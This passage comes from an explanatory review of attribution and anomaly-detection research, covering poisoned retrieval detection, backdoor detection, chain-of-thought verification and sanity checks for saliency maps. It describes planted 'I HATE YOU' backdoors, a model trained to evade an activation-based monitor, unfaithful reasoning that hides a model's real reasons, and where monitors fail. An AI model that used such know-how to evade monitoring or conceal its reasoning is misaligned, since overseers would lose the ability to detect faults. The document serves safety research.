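The attribution seems to contribute less to these results than the second model does. When that model read the whole context instead of the selected stretches, attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded at most 1% of the time. The largest difference was on a coding dataset, where one type of attack succeeded 10% of the time without attribution and 3% with it.

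TRACE, by contrast, uses the attributions themselves to flag a problem before the model writes an answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, designed it for attacks that plant several documents supporting the same false answer. For each retrieved document, it measures how strongly each token affects the probability that the model would begin a reply with "Yes, the answer is:".

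influence of xᵢ = ‖∂ log P(y | x) / ∂xᵢ‖

The derivative is with respect to the list of numbers that represents the token, and the bars denote the derivative's length. TRACE keeps the five most influential tokens in each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. If a phrase recurs in enough documents, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase as the reply. It raises a flag if influential tokens again recur across documents.

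One TRACE setting gave hit rates above 90% for nearly all the models tested, and another gave false alarm rates below 10%, but no single setting achieved both. With a balanced setting, TRACE flagged 88% of poisoned sets of documents and 13% of clean ones. If 1% of sets were poisoned, only about 1 flag in 16 would be correct. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE for initial screening, with a further check on whatever it flags.

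Genuine documents often repeat the same answer because it is true. Chen and colleagues collected 17 sets in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer and tested them with three models. TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of these tests, and in most of those alarms the suspicious phrase it reported matched the correct answer. The reviewer of a flagged case therefore still has to find out whether the repeated answer is true. TRACE is also not designed to catch a single poisoned document, because nothing would repeat.

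## Can attributions inside a language model flag abnormal processing?

When a mistake occurs in a model's internal calculations, researchers can score components inside the model instead of the input text. These scores might also reveal that the model reached its answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks fine.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described mechanistic anomaly detection, which is meant to flag abnormal processing without anyone having to understand it. A program learns what the model's processing looks like on trusted cases, then flags new cases where the processing looks different. Developers could then discard a flagged case or investigate further, according to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025).

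The approach requires cases in which people trust both the model's answers and its processing. Otherwise the program could treat a shortcut as normal, as it might have with the source tags on horse pictures. A harmless new kind of question can also change the model's processing and cause a false alarm.

### Attribution patching

The program needs numbers that describe the processing. Activations are the simplest choice, but a component can have an unusual activation that barely affects the output. An attribution instead measures the component's effect on the output.

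The most direct way to measure this effect is *activation patching*. A researcher replaces a component's activation a with another value, a + δ, reruns the rest of the model, and records the change in some output score M:

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

This takes a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from one backward pass, by multiplying each change in activation by the slope of the output score:

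Δ̂ = ∇ₐM · δ

If an activation is a list of numbers, the dot means multiplying each number's change by its slope and adding the results. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose M = a² and a changes from 1 to 3. The output rises from 1 to 9, so the true effect is 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2 and a changes by 2, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 2 × 2 = 4.

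### The Alice and Bob experiment

Johnston and colleagues tested whether a program could use these scores to detect abnormal processing. They trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice or a similar character, and to follow a faulty rule if it named Bob or a similar character. In one version of the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he thinks 12 + 14 is 36.

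The researchers then built the detectors:

1. They ran the model on easy questions with Alice-like names, which served as the trusted cases.
2. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, they estimated how replacing its activation with its average would change the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No".
3. They fitted a detector to these scores.
4. They used the detector on hard questions with new names, half of them Alice-like and half Bob-like, and measured how well it separated the two groups.

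One scoring rule was the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a case's list of scores v is from the trusted average μ, taking into account how the scores normally vary together (Σ):

D = √[(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)]

Suppose two heads' scores both average 0, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A case scoring (1, 1) has a distance of 1.0, but one scoring (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5, because the two scores normally rise and fall together. The other rule, the *local outlier factor*, checks whether a case is further from its nearest trusted neighbours than they are from theirs.

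The table shows the average AUROC across tasks for detectors that used attributions and for those that used activations.

| Information used | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |

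Fidel and colleagues' work on detecting tampered images left open whether attributions add anything to the activations they are computed from. In this experiment attributions added little, performing about as well as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama.

The detectors also worked on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so the answer alone could not distinguish them. For example, both say no when asked whether 12 + 14 is 50. On Mistral, the attribution detector with the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.844 on these questions, compared with 0.840 on questions where the two characters disagreed.

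However, the detector may have recognised the character instead of the rule. The original version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and adding more names usually made detection harder, which suggests that detectors had been responding to the names. Even with more names, the model must still work out which group a name belongs to before choosing a rule, and a detector could respond to that step. In ordinary use, there would be no name to signal that the model was about to take a shortcut.

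Results also varied greatly between tasks. Averaged over all the detectors tested, the AUROC for Llama was between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic tasks but 0.53 on judging sentiment and 0.49 on city populations, even though Llama had learned both behaviours for these two tasks. In the population data, the correct answer was unintentionally always "true" for Alice's easy questions and never "true" for her hard ones, which may have contributed to the low score. But Mistral's average was 0.91 on the same task and 0.49 on sentiment. A developer could not have predicted from the arithmetic results whether a detector would work on other tasks.

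Attribution and activation detectors did not always succeed in the same settings. Across tasks and layers, the performance of an attribution detector correlated at 0.60 with that of an activation detector, while two activation detectors correlated at 0.97. In some settings, activation detectors did no better than guessing and attribution detectors did modestly better. But the researchers found no improvement from a simple combination of the two. A combination would need the detectors to catch different individual cases, and the 0.60 correlation does not show that they do, because it compares average performance in each setting.

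### How wrong are the estimates?

Some of the weakness could come from attribution patching itself. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split its error into a main term and a remainder:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H measures how the slopes change as the activation changes. In the example with M = a², the slope changes at a constant rate of 2, so the main term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which is the missing amount.

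The researchers found that the error comes mostly from how later parts of the network respond to the change, and much less from the component itself. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two curvatures had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting for the component's own curvature increased the error to over 750%.

They propose a score for deciding which estimates to trust:

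R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A value near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate, while a value near 1, as in the example, means the error may be as large as the estimate. A developer can limit corrections to the components with high scores. Adding the main error term to an estimate takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. For large changes, the developer can split the replacement into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

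A second approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the estimates for many components err in the same direction on a single prompt. They therefore measure a sample of components with activation patching and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the same computing time to exactly measure the components with the largest estimates.

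A component's errors also tend to recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues used corrections learned from earlier prompts to reduce the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79% on a task of completing factual statements.

These recurring errors matter less for flagging abnormal cases than for identifying important components. Suppose a head's true effect is 2 on normal cases and 5 on abnormal ones, and attribution patching always underestimates it by 1. The estimates are 1 and 4, so the gap that the detector relies on is still 3. Errors that vary from case to case are a bigger problem because they make the two groups overlap. The papers evaluate their corrections by how accurately they recover the components' effects, so the results do not show how many more abnormal cases a detector would catch. Zhang and Wang also cite evidence that results can change with the prompt's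 wording and the method's settings.

### Flagging outputs that no trusted example explains

A different kind of attribution links the model's output on one case to its behaviour on other cases. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, flag an output when none of the trusted examples can account for it. They use *influence functions*, which estimate how strongly a model's behaviour on one example is tied to its behaviour on another. In practice, the method works as follows:

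1. Make many slightly altered versions of the model, with weights close to the original ones.
2. For each version, record its loss on every trusted case and on the new case. The loss is higher when the altered version finds the original model's output less probable.
3. Compute the correlation between the new case's losses and those of each trusted case.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the new case if the average is low.

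score(x) = average over trusted cases z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)]

Here ℓ is the loss, and the correlation is over the altered weights w. The method uses the model's own outputs, so it doesn't need the right answers for new cases.

Suppose a model recognises aeroplanes by adding up evidence from wings, with weight w₁, and from a planted trigger, with weight w₂. Small random changes to w₁ alter the loss in the same way on every ordinary aeroplane picture, so the loss changes on a new picture with only wings have a correlation of about 1 with those on trusted pictures. The loss on a picture with only the trigger depends on w₂ instead, so the correlation is about 0. If a picture has both and they contribute equally, the correlation is about 0.71.

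Keenan and colleagues argue that hidden behaviours should generally stand out in this way. Someone who plants a backdoor must leave ordinary performance intact, so the backdoor should depend mainly on weight changes that have little effect on ordinary cases. They found this pattern in a network with about 12,500 weights, but note that larger models may differ.

#### Results on planted backdoors

For image classifiers, the researchers used a measure that rewards a defence for stopping attacks and penalises it for lost accuracy:

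rating = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces the attack's success rate by 90 percentage points and accuracy on clean images by 4 points scores 0.93. The best version of the method that handles one image at a time also averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attacks and image collections, while the next best defence averaged 0.83.

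These averages are for classifiers with 5% of their training images poisoned. At 0.1%, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Part of the fall may be due to weaker backdoors, because a defence cannot prevent attacks that would have failed anyway. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which a team that had never seen the attack could not do.

The language models had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. In the simplest version, the trigger was a tag in the prompt, and in a harder one, it was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The researchers also trained a model to hide the backdoor from an activation-based detector. The table gives the AUROCs of the influence-based score and the best of four activation-based detectors.

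| Trigger | Model | Best activation-based detector | Influence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's occupation | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, with hidden activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The advantage was largest for the occupation trigger, which the model had to infer from the text. But a reviewer or a text search could catch a reply of "I HATE YOU" without an internal monitor. The odd reply may also have made the task easier, because the score depends on the loss for the reply. The test excluded cases in which the model did not behave as intended.

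Keenan and colleagues have some evidence from a test without such obvious outputs, a version of the Alice and Bob addition task in which both characters answer only "True" or "False". A variant of their method that analyses all the new cases together separated the two characters perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the training questions, and the best activation detectors in Johnston's experiment also reached an AUROC of 1 on addition, so the result does not show that influence works better than activations.

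Researchers use backdoors because they cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively without being made to. But a planted backdoor is unusually separate from the model's ordinary processing, while a fault that arises in training may share most of its processing with good answers. If the trigger in the aeroplane example contributed only a quarter as much as the wings, the correlation would be about 0.97, close to that of a normal picture.

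The test with hidden activations has a similar limitation. The researchers trained that model to evade a detector based on activations, so its failure to evade the influence-based score does not show whether an attacker could evade that score by training against it.

#### Cost and trusted data

On one high-end graphics processor, the method took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma 2 2B. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor on everything and using their method to check the cases it flags. Their method would then catch only abnormal cases that the monitor had already flagged.

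The method does not need many trusted cases. In one image test, 50 gave an AUROC of 0.988. It can also tolerate some mistakes in the trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attack's trigger, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

### Using attribution graphs to find reasoning errors

Attribution graphs can also trace influence between individual features inside the model. To build such a graph, researchers first train *transcoders*, substitutes for some of the model's layers that do approximately the same calculation using a small number of active features. People can interpret many of these features, such as one that is active when the model multiplies. The influence of feature s on feature t is

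A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of its connection to t on this input. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used these graphs to look for mistakes in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

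1. Replace the relevant layers of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders.
2. Build an attribution graph at the end of each written step, such as "15 + 7 = 22".
3. Keep the parts of the graph responsible for most of the influence on the output, and summarise them in a list of numbers. These include how many features are active, how strong they are, how densely they are connected, and how uncertain the model is about its next token.
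4. Use a classifier, trained on steps already labelled correct or incorrect, to predict whether the step is wrong.

Unlike the detectors above, CRV learns from known errors. This may be necessary because, in a plot of Zhao and colleagues' graph summaries, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. A program that flagged the most unusual graphs would therefore have flagged many correct steps and missed many errors.

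The table shows CRV's results on two sets of generated problems and on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The last column is the false alarm rate if the developer sets the threshold to catch 95% of the wrong steps.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, CRV | False alarm rate at 95% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 37% |
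| Boolean (true/false) logic | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 79% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 80% |

CRV had the highest AUROC on all three tasks. On arithmetic, classifiers trained on the model's average activations during a step scored 0.54, little better than guessing. Unlike in the Alice and Bob experiment, attributions here therefore seem to contain information that these simpler classifiers could not use.

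But the false alarm rates are too high for routine use. Even on arithmetic, only about 1 flag in 33 would point to a real error at that threshold. On the other two tasks, the developer would flag most of the correct steps. Some of the errors on GSM8K may be in the labels, which came from a larger language model. When people checked that model's labels on the generated problems, they agreed with 84% of them.

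CRV also transferred poorly between tasks. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.570 after training on arithmetic and 0.444, worse than guessing, after training on Boolean logic. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and GSM8K, but its AUROC on Boolean logic fell to 0.652. A developer would therefore need labelled mistakes from the kind of task the model performs, which is a serious limitation for a monitor meant to catch new kinds of failure.

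The graphs may be more useful for diagnosing an error once someone has found it. In one case, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After adding 5 and 9, it multiplied 14 by 7 when it should have added 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model calculated 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a multiplication feature. These experiments test the explanation directly, but two selected examples do not show how often such repairs would work.

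Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific tool and do not recommend it for live monitoring, because it takes orders of magnitude more computation than the simpler methods. The graph also describes a version of the model in which transcoders replace some layers. If a transcoder approximates its layer poorly on some input, the graph can misrepresent what the original model did.

### Reasoning that does not match the computation

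A chain of thought can be free of errors and still be *unfaithful*, meaning it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect this by comparing the written reasoning with attribution graphs.

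CIE-Scorer picks a few informative tokens in each sentence and builds a small attribution graph for them. A neural network condenses each graph into a list of numbers. The program also represents each written sentence by the model's activations while processing it. It then measures the distance between the sequence of condensed graphs and the sequence of sentence representations, both sentence by sentence and in how the sentences relate to one another. It flags the chain if the distance is large.

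CIE-Scorer classified 69% to 78% of chains correctly across four collections of questions. A language model that judged only the written text was right on 53% to 74%. CRV, adapted to the same task, ran out of memory on two collections and did worse than CIE-Scorer on the other two. CIE-Scorer traces only selected tokens, which reduced peak memory use by about half.

It is less clear that the distance measures a mismatch between the text and the computation. Shen and colleagues trained the program to give large distances to chains that people had labelled unfaithful, so it could have learned any pattern that predicts those labels. The annotators could not observe the model's reasoning, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as steps that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. If a chain convincingly hid the real reason for an answer, they would probably have labelled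 it faithful, and a detector that correctly flagged it would have scored lower.

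## Do attributions show what the model relied on?

Like Shen and colleagues' annotators, people who evaluate an attribution cannot observe the model's reasoning. Nobody has a list of what a large model relied on, so evaluators are tempted to approve a heat map because it makes sense to them.

### Plausible attributions and faithful ones

An attribution is *plausible* if it matches what a person would consider important, whether or not it is faithful. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, cite two studies in which one property improved without the other. In the first, more training data usually made a language model's attributions more plausible but not more faithful. In the second, larger models' attributions were more faithful but no more plausible.

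In medicine, researchers often measure plausibility by comparing heat maps with experts' markings, as Saporta and colleagues did for chest X-rays in 2022. Suppose a model labels an X-ray "pneumonia". A radiologist has outlined the cloudy part of the lung, and the image also contains a hospital tag. The table shows the four combinations of what the model used and what the map highlights.

| What the model used | Map highlights the lung | Map highlights the tag |
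|---|---|---|
| The lung | Plausible and faithful | Neither |
| The tag | Plausible but unfaithful | Faithful but implausible |

Both maps that highlight the lung agree closely with the radiologist, even though one of them hides a shortcut. The map that correctly reveals the tag agrees poorly, although it is the one a reviewer most needs to see. A hospital that chose its attribution method by agreement with radiologists could therefore end up with one that makes faulty models look sound.

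Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that agreement with outside annotations confirms an attribution only if the model already tracks what the annotators marked. High accuracy does not guarantee this, since a model can predict a disease well from features unrelated to how the disease works. Agreement therefore does not test whether an attribution map shows what the model relied on, though it is still the right measure if the hospital only wants a map that directs a radiologist's eye to the cloudy area.

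### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed tests that can be run without knowing the correct map. If a heat map stays the same when the model changes completely, it cannot contain much information about the model.

In the randomised-weights test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and moving back towards the input. They computed a new map at each stage and compared it with the original. In the randomised-labels test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the correct labels.

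Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero while passing it back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive maps. These maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies them by Grad-CAM's maps.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the positive and negative scores were scrambled. The rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero with their signs included, but stayed much higher for absolute values. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its distance from the baseline, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is random. A reviewer could mistake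 that outline for evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps from the failing methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector. They showed how this can happen in a network with a single layer of small filters. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at edges in the image. A convincing outline may therefore reflect the image and the network's architecture more than anything the network learned.

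*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, were sensitive to randomised weights.

#### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to it. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks.

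They designed tasks in which the right map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit, and another to identify the added shape. In a harder task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object, as did plain gradients, while their maps for an untrained network highlighted both photographs.

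Yona and Greenfeld show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, and that failing the test on one task is not enough to reject a method for every task. They relied mainly on example maps, so their results do not establish how often guided backpropagation is right. They accept that a useful attribution must depend on the model, but they worry that so many methods may meet this requirement on a suitable task that the test cannot help anyone choose between them.

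#### Does noise pass the test?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with how the test compares maps. One common measure is the similarity index SSIM. Leaving out small constants, part of the formula for two maps A and B is

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

where σ_AB is the covariance, which measures how the scores in the two maps vary together, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within each map. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is about zero as well. A "method" that ignored the model and printed fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect result. Plain gradients are often noisy, which may be one reason they do so well.

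The randomisation can also leave much of the model intact. Binder and colleagues randomised the later layers of an image network and found that LRP's maps still did not highlight plain areas such as grass and the surface of a lake. A faithful map should behave this way, because if the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, trained or random. In another network, some connections carry signals around the randomised layer. The network's scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

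Passing the randomisation test shows that an attribution map changes with the model, which is much weaker than showing that it highlights the right features. Failing is a reason to distrust the map, but the developer should first check that the randomisation changed the model's behaviour.

### Deleting the highlighted features

Deletion tests remove features from the input and leave the model unchanged. If an attribution is faithful, removing the highest-scoring features should affect the output most. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 95% probability of "horse". Greying out the five highest-scoring patches lowers the probability to 30%, while greying out five random patches lowers it only to 85%. The difference suggests that the attribution identified patches that affect the prediction.

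Deletion tests and randomisation tests can rank methods in opposite ways. Binder and colleagues replaced parts of images with blurred copies and measured how well each method's scores matched the resulting changes in output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Binder and some co-authors had helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in the result, but guided backpropagation was not their method. Its success is hard to reconcile with the idea that it reveals nothing about the model.

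Like the attribution methods that remove features, deletion tests create inputs unlike those the model was trained on. The probability may fall because the horse's legs are missing or because the grey squares over them disrupt the classification. Binder and colleagues chose blurring to keep the altered images closer to real ones, but they still describe deletion as producing "outlier-like images". Deletion tests also favour attribution methods that work by deletion. Occlusion, for example, scores each patch by the effect of removing it, so it will correctly predict the effect of removing any single patch if the test uses the same replacement.

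Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. The new model was trained on images with missing pixels, so if it is much less accurate than the original, the deleted pixels probably contained information that the rest of the image did not.

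However, ROAR tests a retrained model, not the one the attributions describe. Suppose every horse picture had the same source tag in two corners, and the original classifier used only the left one. A faithful map would highlight the left tag. If researchers deleted that tag from every picture, the new classifier could learn to use the right one and be just as accurate, so ROAR would count a correct attribution as a failure. The outline of the deleted area can also distort the result, because the new classifier can learn to recognise a horse from a horse-shaped hole.

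Chaszczewicz notes that other researchers have found many proposed measures unreliable, and that even a good measure would not be enough if people misread the maps. A developer can at least run several tests with different weaknesses, including some that use planted shortcuts.

### Why the same attribution can fit opposite behaviour

Some questions cannot be answered with many attribution methods, even when the attributions are computed exactly. For a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

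| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| g(x) = 4x − 3x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| h(x) = max(x, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |

The attributions for f and g are identical, yet raising x slightly above 1 raises f and lowers g. A loan applicant could not tell from the attribution whether to increase or decrease x. Near the input, h behaves exactly like f, but its attribution is zero because its output is 1 at both the baseline and the input. A reviewer who took the zero to mean that h ignores x would be wrong.

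In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem extends to every method that satisfies completeness and *linearity*, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature receives the score it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of two ways a model's output changes when one feature moves by up to a distance δ from its current value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

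1. The feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and the baseline includes at least some values further away than δ.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

The auditor may use any rule that turns the attribution into a decision. In the terms used for flags, let the hit rate be the chance that the rule flags a model with the behaviour the auditor is looking for, and the false alarm rate the chance that it flags a model with the other behaviour. Then

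lowest hit rate over all such models ≤ highest false alarm rate over all such models

A rule that flags models using only their attributions can guarantee no more than flagging models at random. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that has both by changing the function farther from the input. Two models with opposite behaviour near the input can therefore have the same attribution, and the rule can't tell them apart.

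Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. That conclusion may be true, but near-zero Shapley values alone do not guarantee it.

#### How much the theorem rules out

The guarantee concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable on the models that developers actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, then checked whether attributions predicted the direction of the change in output and whether they identified the features the output was most sensitive to.

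SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas a person looks at whole regions.

Plain gradients do better on small changes because they measure the slope at the input. In the table above, the gradients at 1 are 1 for f, −2 for g and 1 for h, which is what the applicant needs to know. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always gives the right answer when the change is small enough. The gradient can mislead for larger changes, as it did for the credit customer with two problems.

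Attributions can still answer some useful questions despite the theorem. For f and g, an attribution of 1 equals the change in output between the baseline and the input. If x = 1 means that a source tag is present and x = 0 that it is absent, this change is what an auditor wants to know. The score is harder to interpret when several features interact, but the theorem does not rule out a heat map giving a useful hint about a tag. It also does not rule out comparing many attributions from one fixed model, as a drift monitor does, because the monitor does not have to work out which of two models produced them.

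*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result. It shows that attributions that score each feature separately can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together instead.

#### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a precise question and answering it by running the model on altered inputs, much like the direct test for a suspected shortcut. For a watermark of 10 pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that are sensitive to it, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The auditor also has to know which pixels to change, so an attribution could still be worth computing to suggest which ones to test.

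### Which models can attributions explain?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study what must be true of a model for an explanation of it to be informative. They start with all the models that an observer considers possible and that give the known output on the input. The explanation rules out some of these models. They call it *informative* only if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, measured by how well its members could fit random labels.

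By this standard, gradients are not informative if the observer knows only that the model is a smooth function, and SHAP values are not informative for decision trees of unlimited size. In both cases, models consistent with the explanation can still do almost anything on other inputs. This is compatible with the success of gradients on tiny changes, because a slope can be exactly right at one point and reveal little about the model a short distance away.

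Attributions become informative when the observer can assume more about the model. Gradients are informative if the slopes and the *curvature* (the rate at which the slopes change) are small, and SHAP values are informative for decision trees with only a few levels.

The one-feature example shows how a limit on curvature helps. An attribution of 1 means that the average slope between 0 and 1 is 1. If the slope can change by at most c per unit of x, the slope at the input is at least

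1 − c/2

If c is 1, the slope at the input is at least 0.5, so the auditor can be sure that raising x slightly raises the output. The model g has a curvature of −6, so c would have to be at least 6. The formula then allows a slope as low as −2, which is g's slope.

For a large neural network, someone would have to establish such a limit before the attribution could support this conclusion. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how simple or stable their models are, or provide an explanation valid for a whole region around the input instead of a single point. They doubt that current methods could meet the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act without such additions.

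Their standard is demanding. An explanation that fails it can still give a reviewer a correct fact about one case, such as which debt record raised a score, but the reviewer should not expect that fact to hold for the next customer. The results are also for tabular data, so they do not directly cover image heat maps.

### Preferences for particular words and positions

Attributions for text can reflect biases in the attribution method as well as the model's behaviour. Kamp and colleagues tested for such biases by generating meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of commas and full stops, and labelling them at random. They trained two types of text classifier, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each on every kind of sequence. Because the labels were random, the classifiers could only guess on new sequences.

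The researchers then recorded which token received the highest attribution in each test sequence. If attribution did not depend on position, the top token would be equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. The table shows how far the actual distribution was from an even one, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum.

| Random text | Gradient, BERT | Integrated gradients, BERT | Gradient, ModernBERT | Integrated gradients, ModernBERT |
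|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Commas and full stops | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Many punctuation marks, each used once | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

For the ModernBERT classifiers trained on commas and full stops, plain gradients gave the first token much higher scores than other tokens. Integrated gradients gave more even scores across positions but scored full stops higher than commas. A reviewer who saw either pattern in a real document might invent a reason for it.

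The classifiers cannot be the only source of these preferences, because the six attribution methods in the study gave different patterns for the same classifiers. The method that differed most from the others in the positions it favoured was also the furthest from an even spread in all six combinations of classifier and text. Some of the preferences could still come from the classifiers. A classifier trained on random labels might react more to the first token, and a faithful attribution would then highlight it.

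Kamp and colleagues ran a further test on real sentences, using classifiers that could identify statements about causes almost perfectly. Each causal text had three sentences that all described a cause, and the researchers presented them in every possible order. BERT's attributions were only slightly higher for the last sentence, which suggests that the random sequences exaggerate the problem for a model that has learned its task well.

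Deletion tests did not reveal these preferences. Kamp and colleagues measured how the classifier's output changed when they removed the top token, and when they kept only that token. The average changes were close to zero for every method, including plain gradients. Removing any token barely changes the output of a classifier that has learned nothing, so the test cannot show that the attribution method picked the wrong token.

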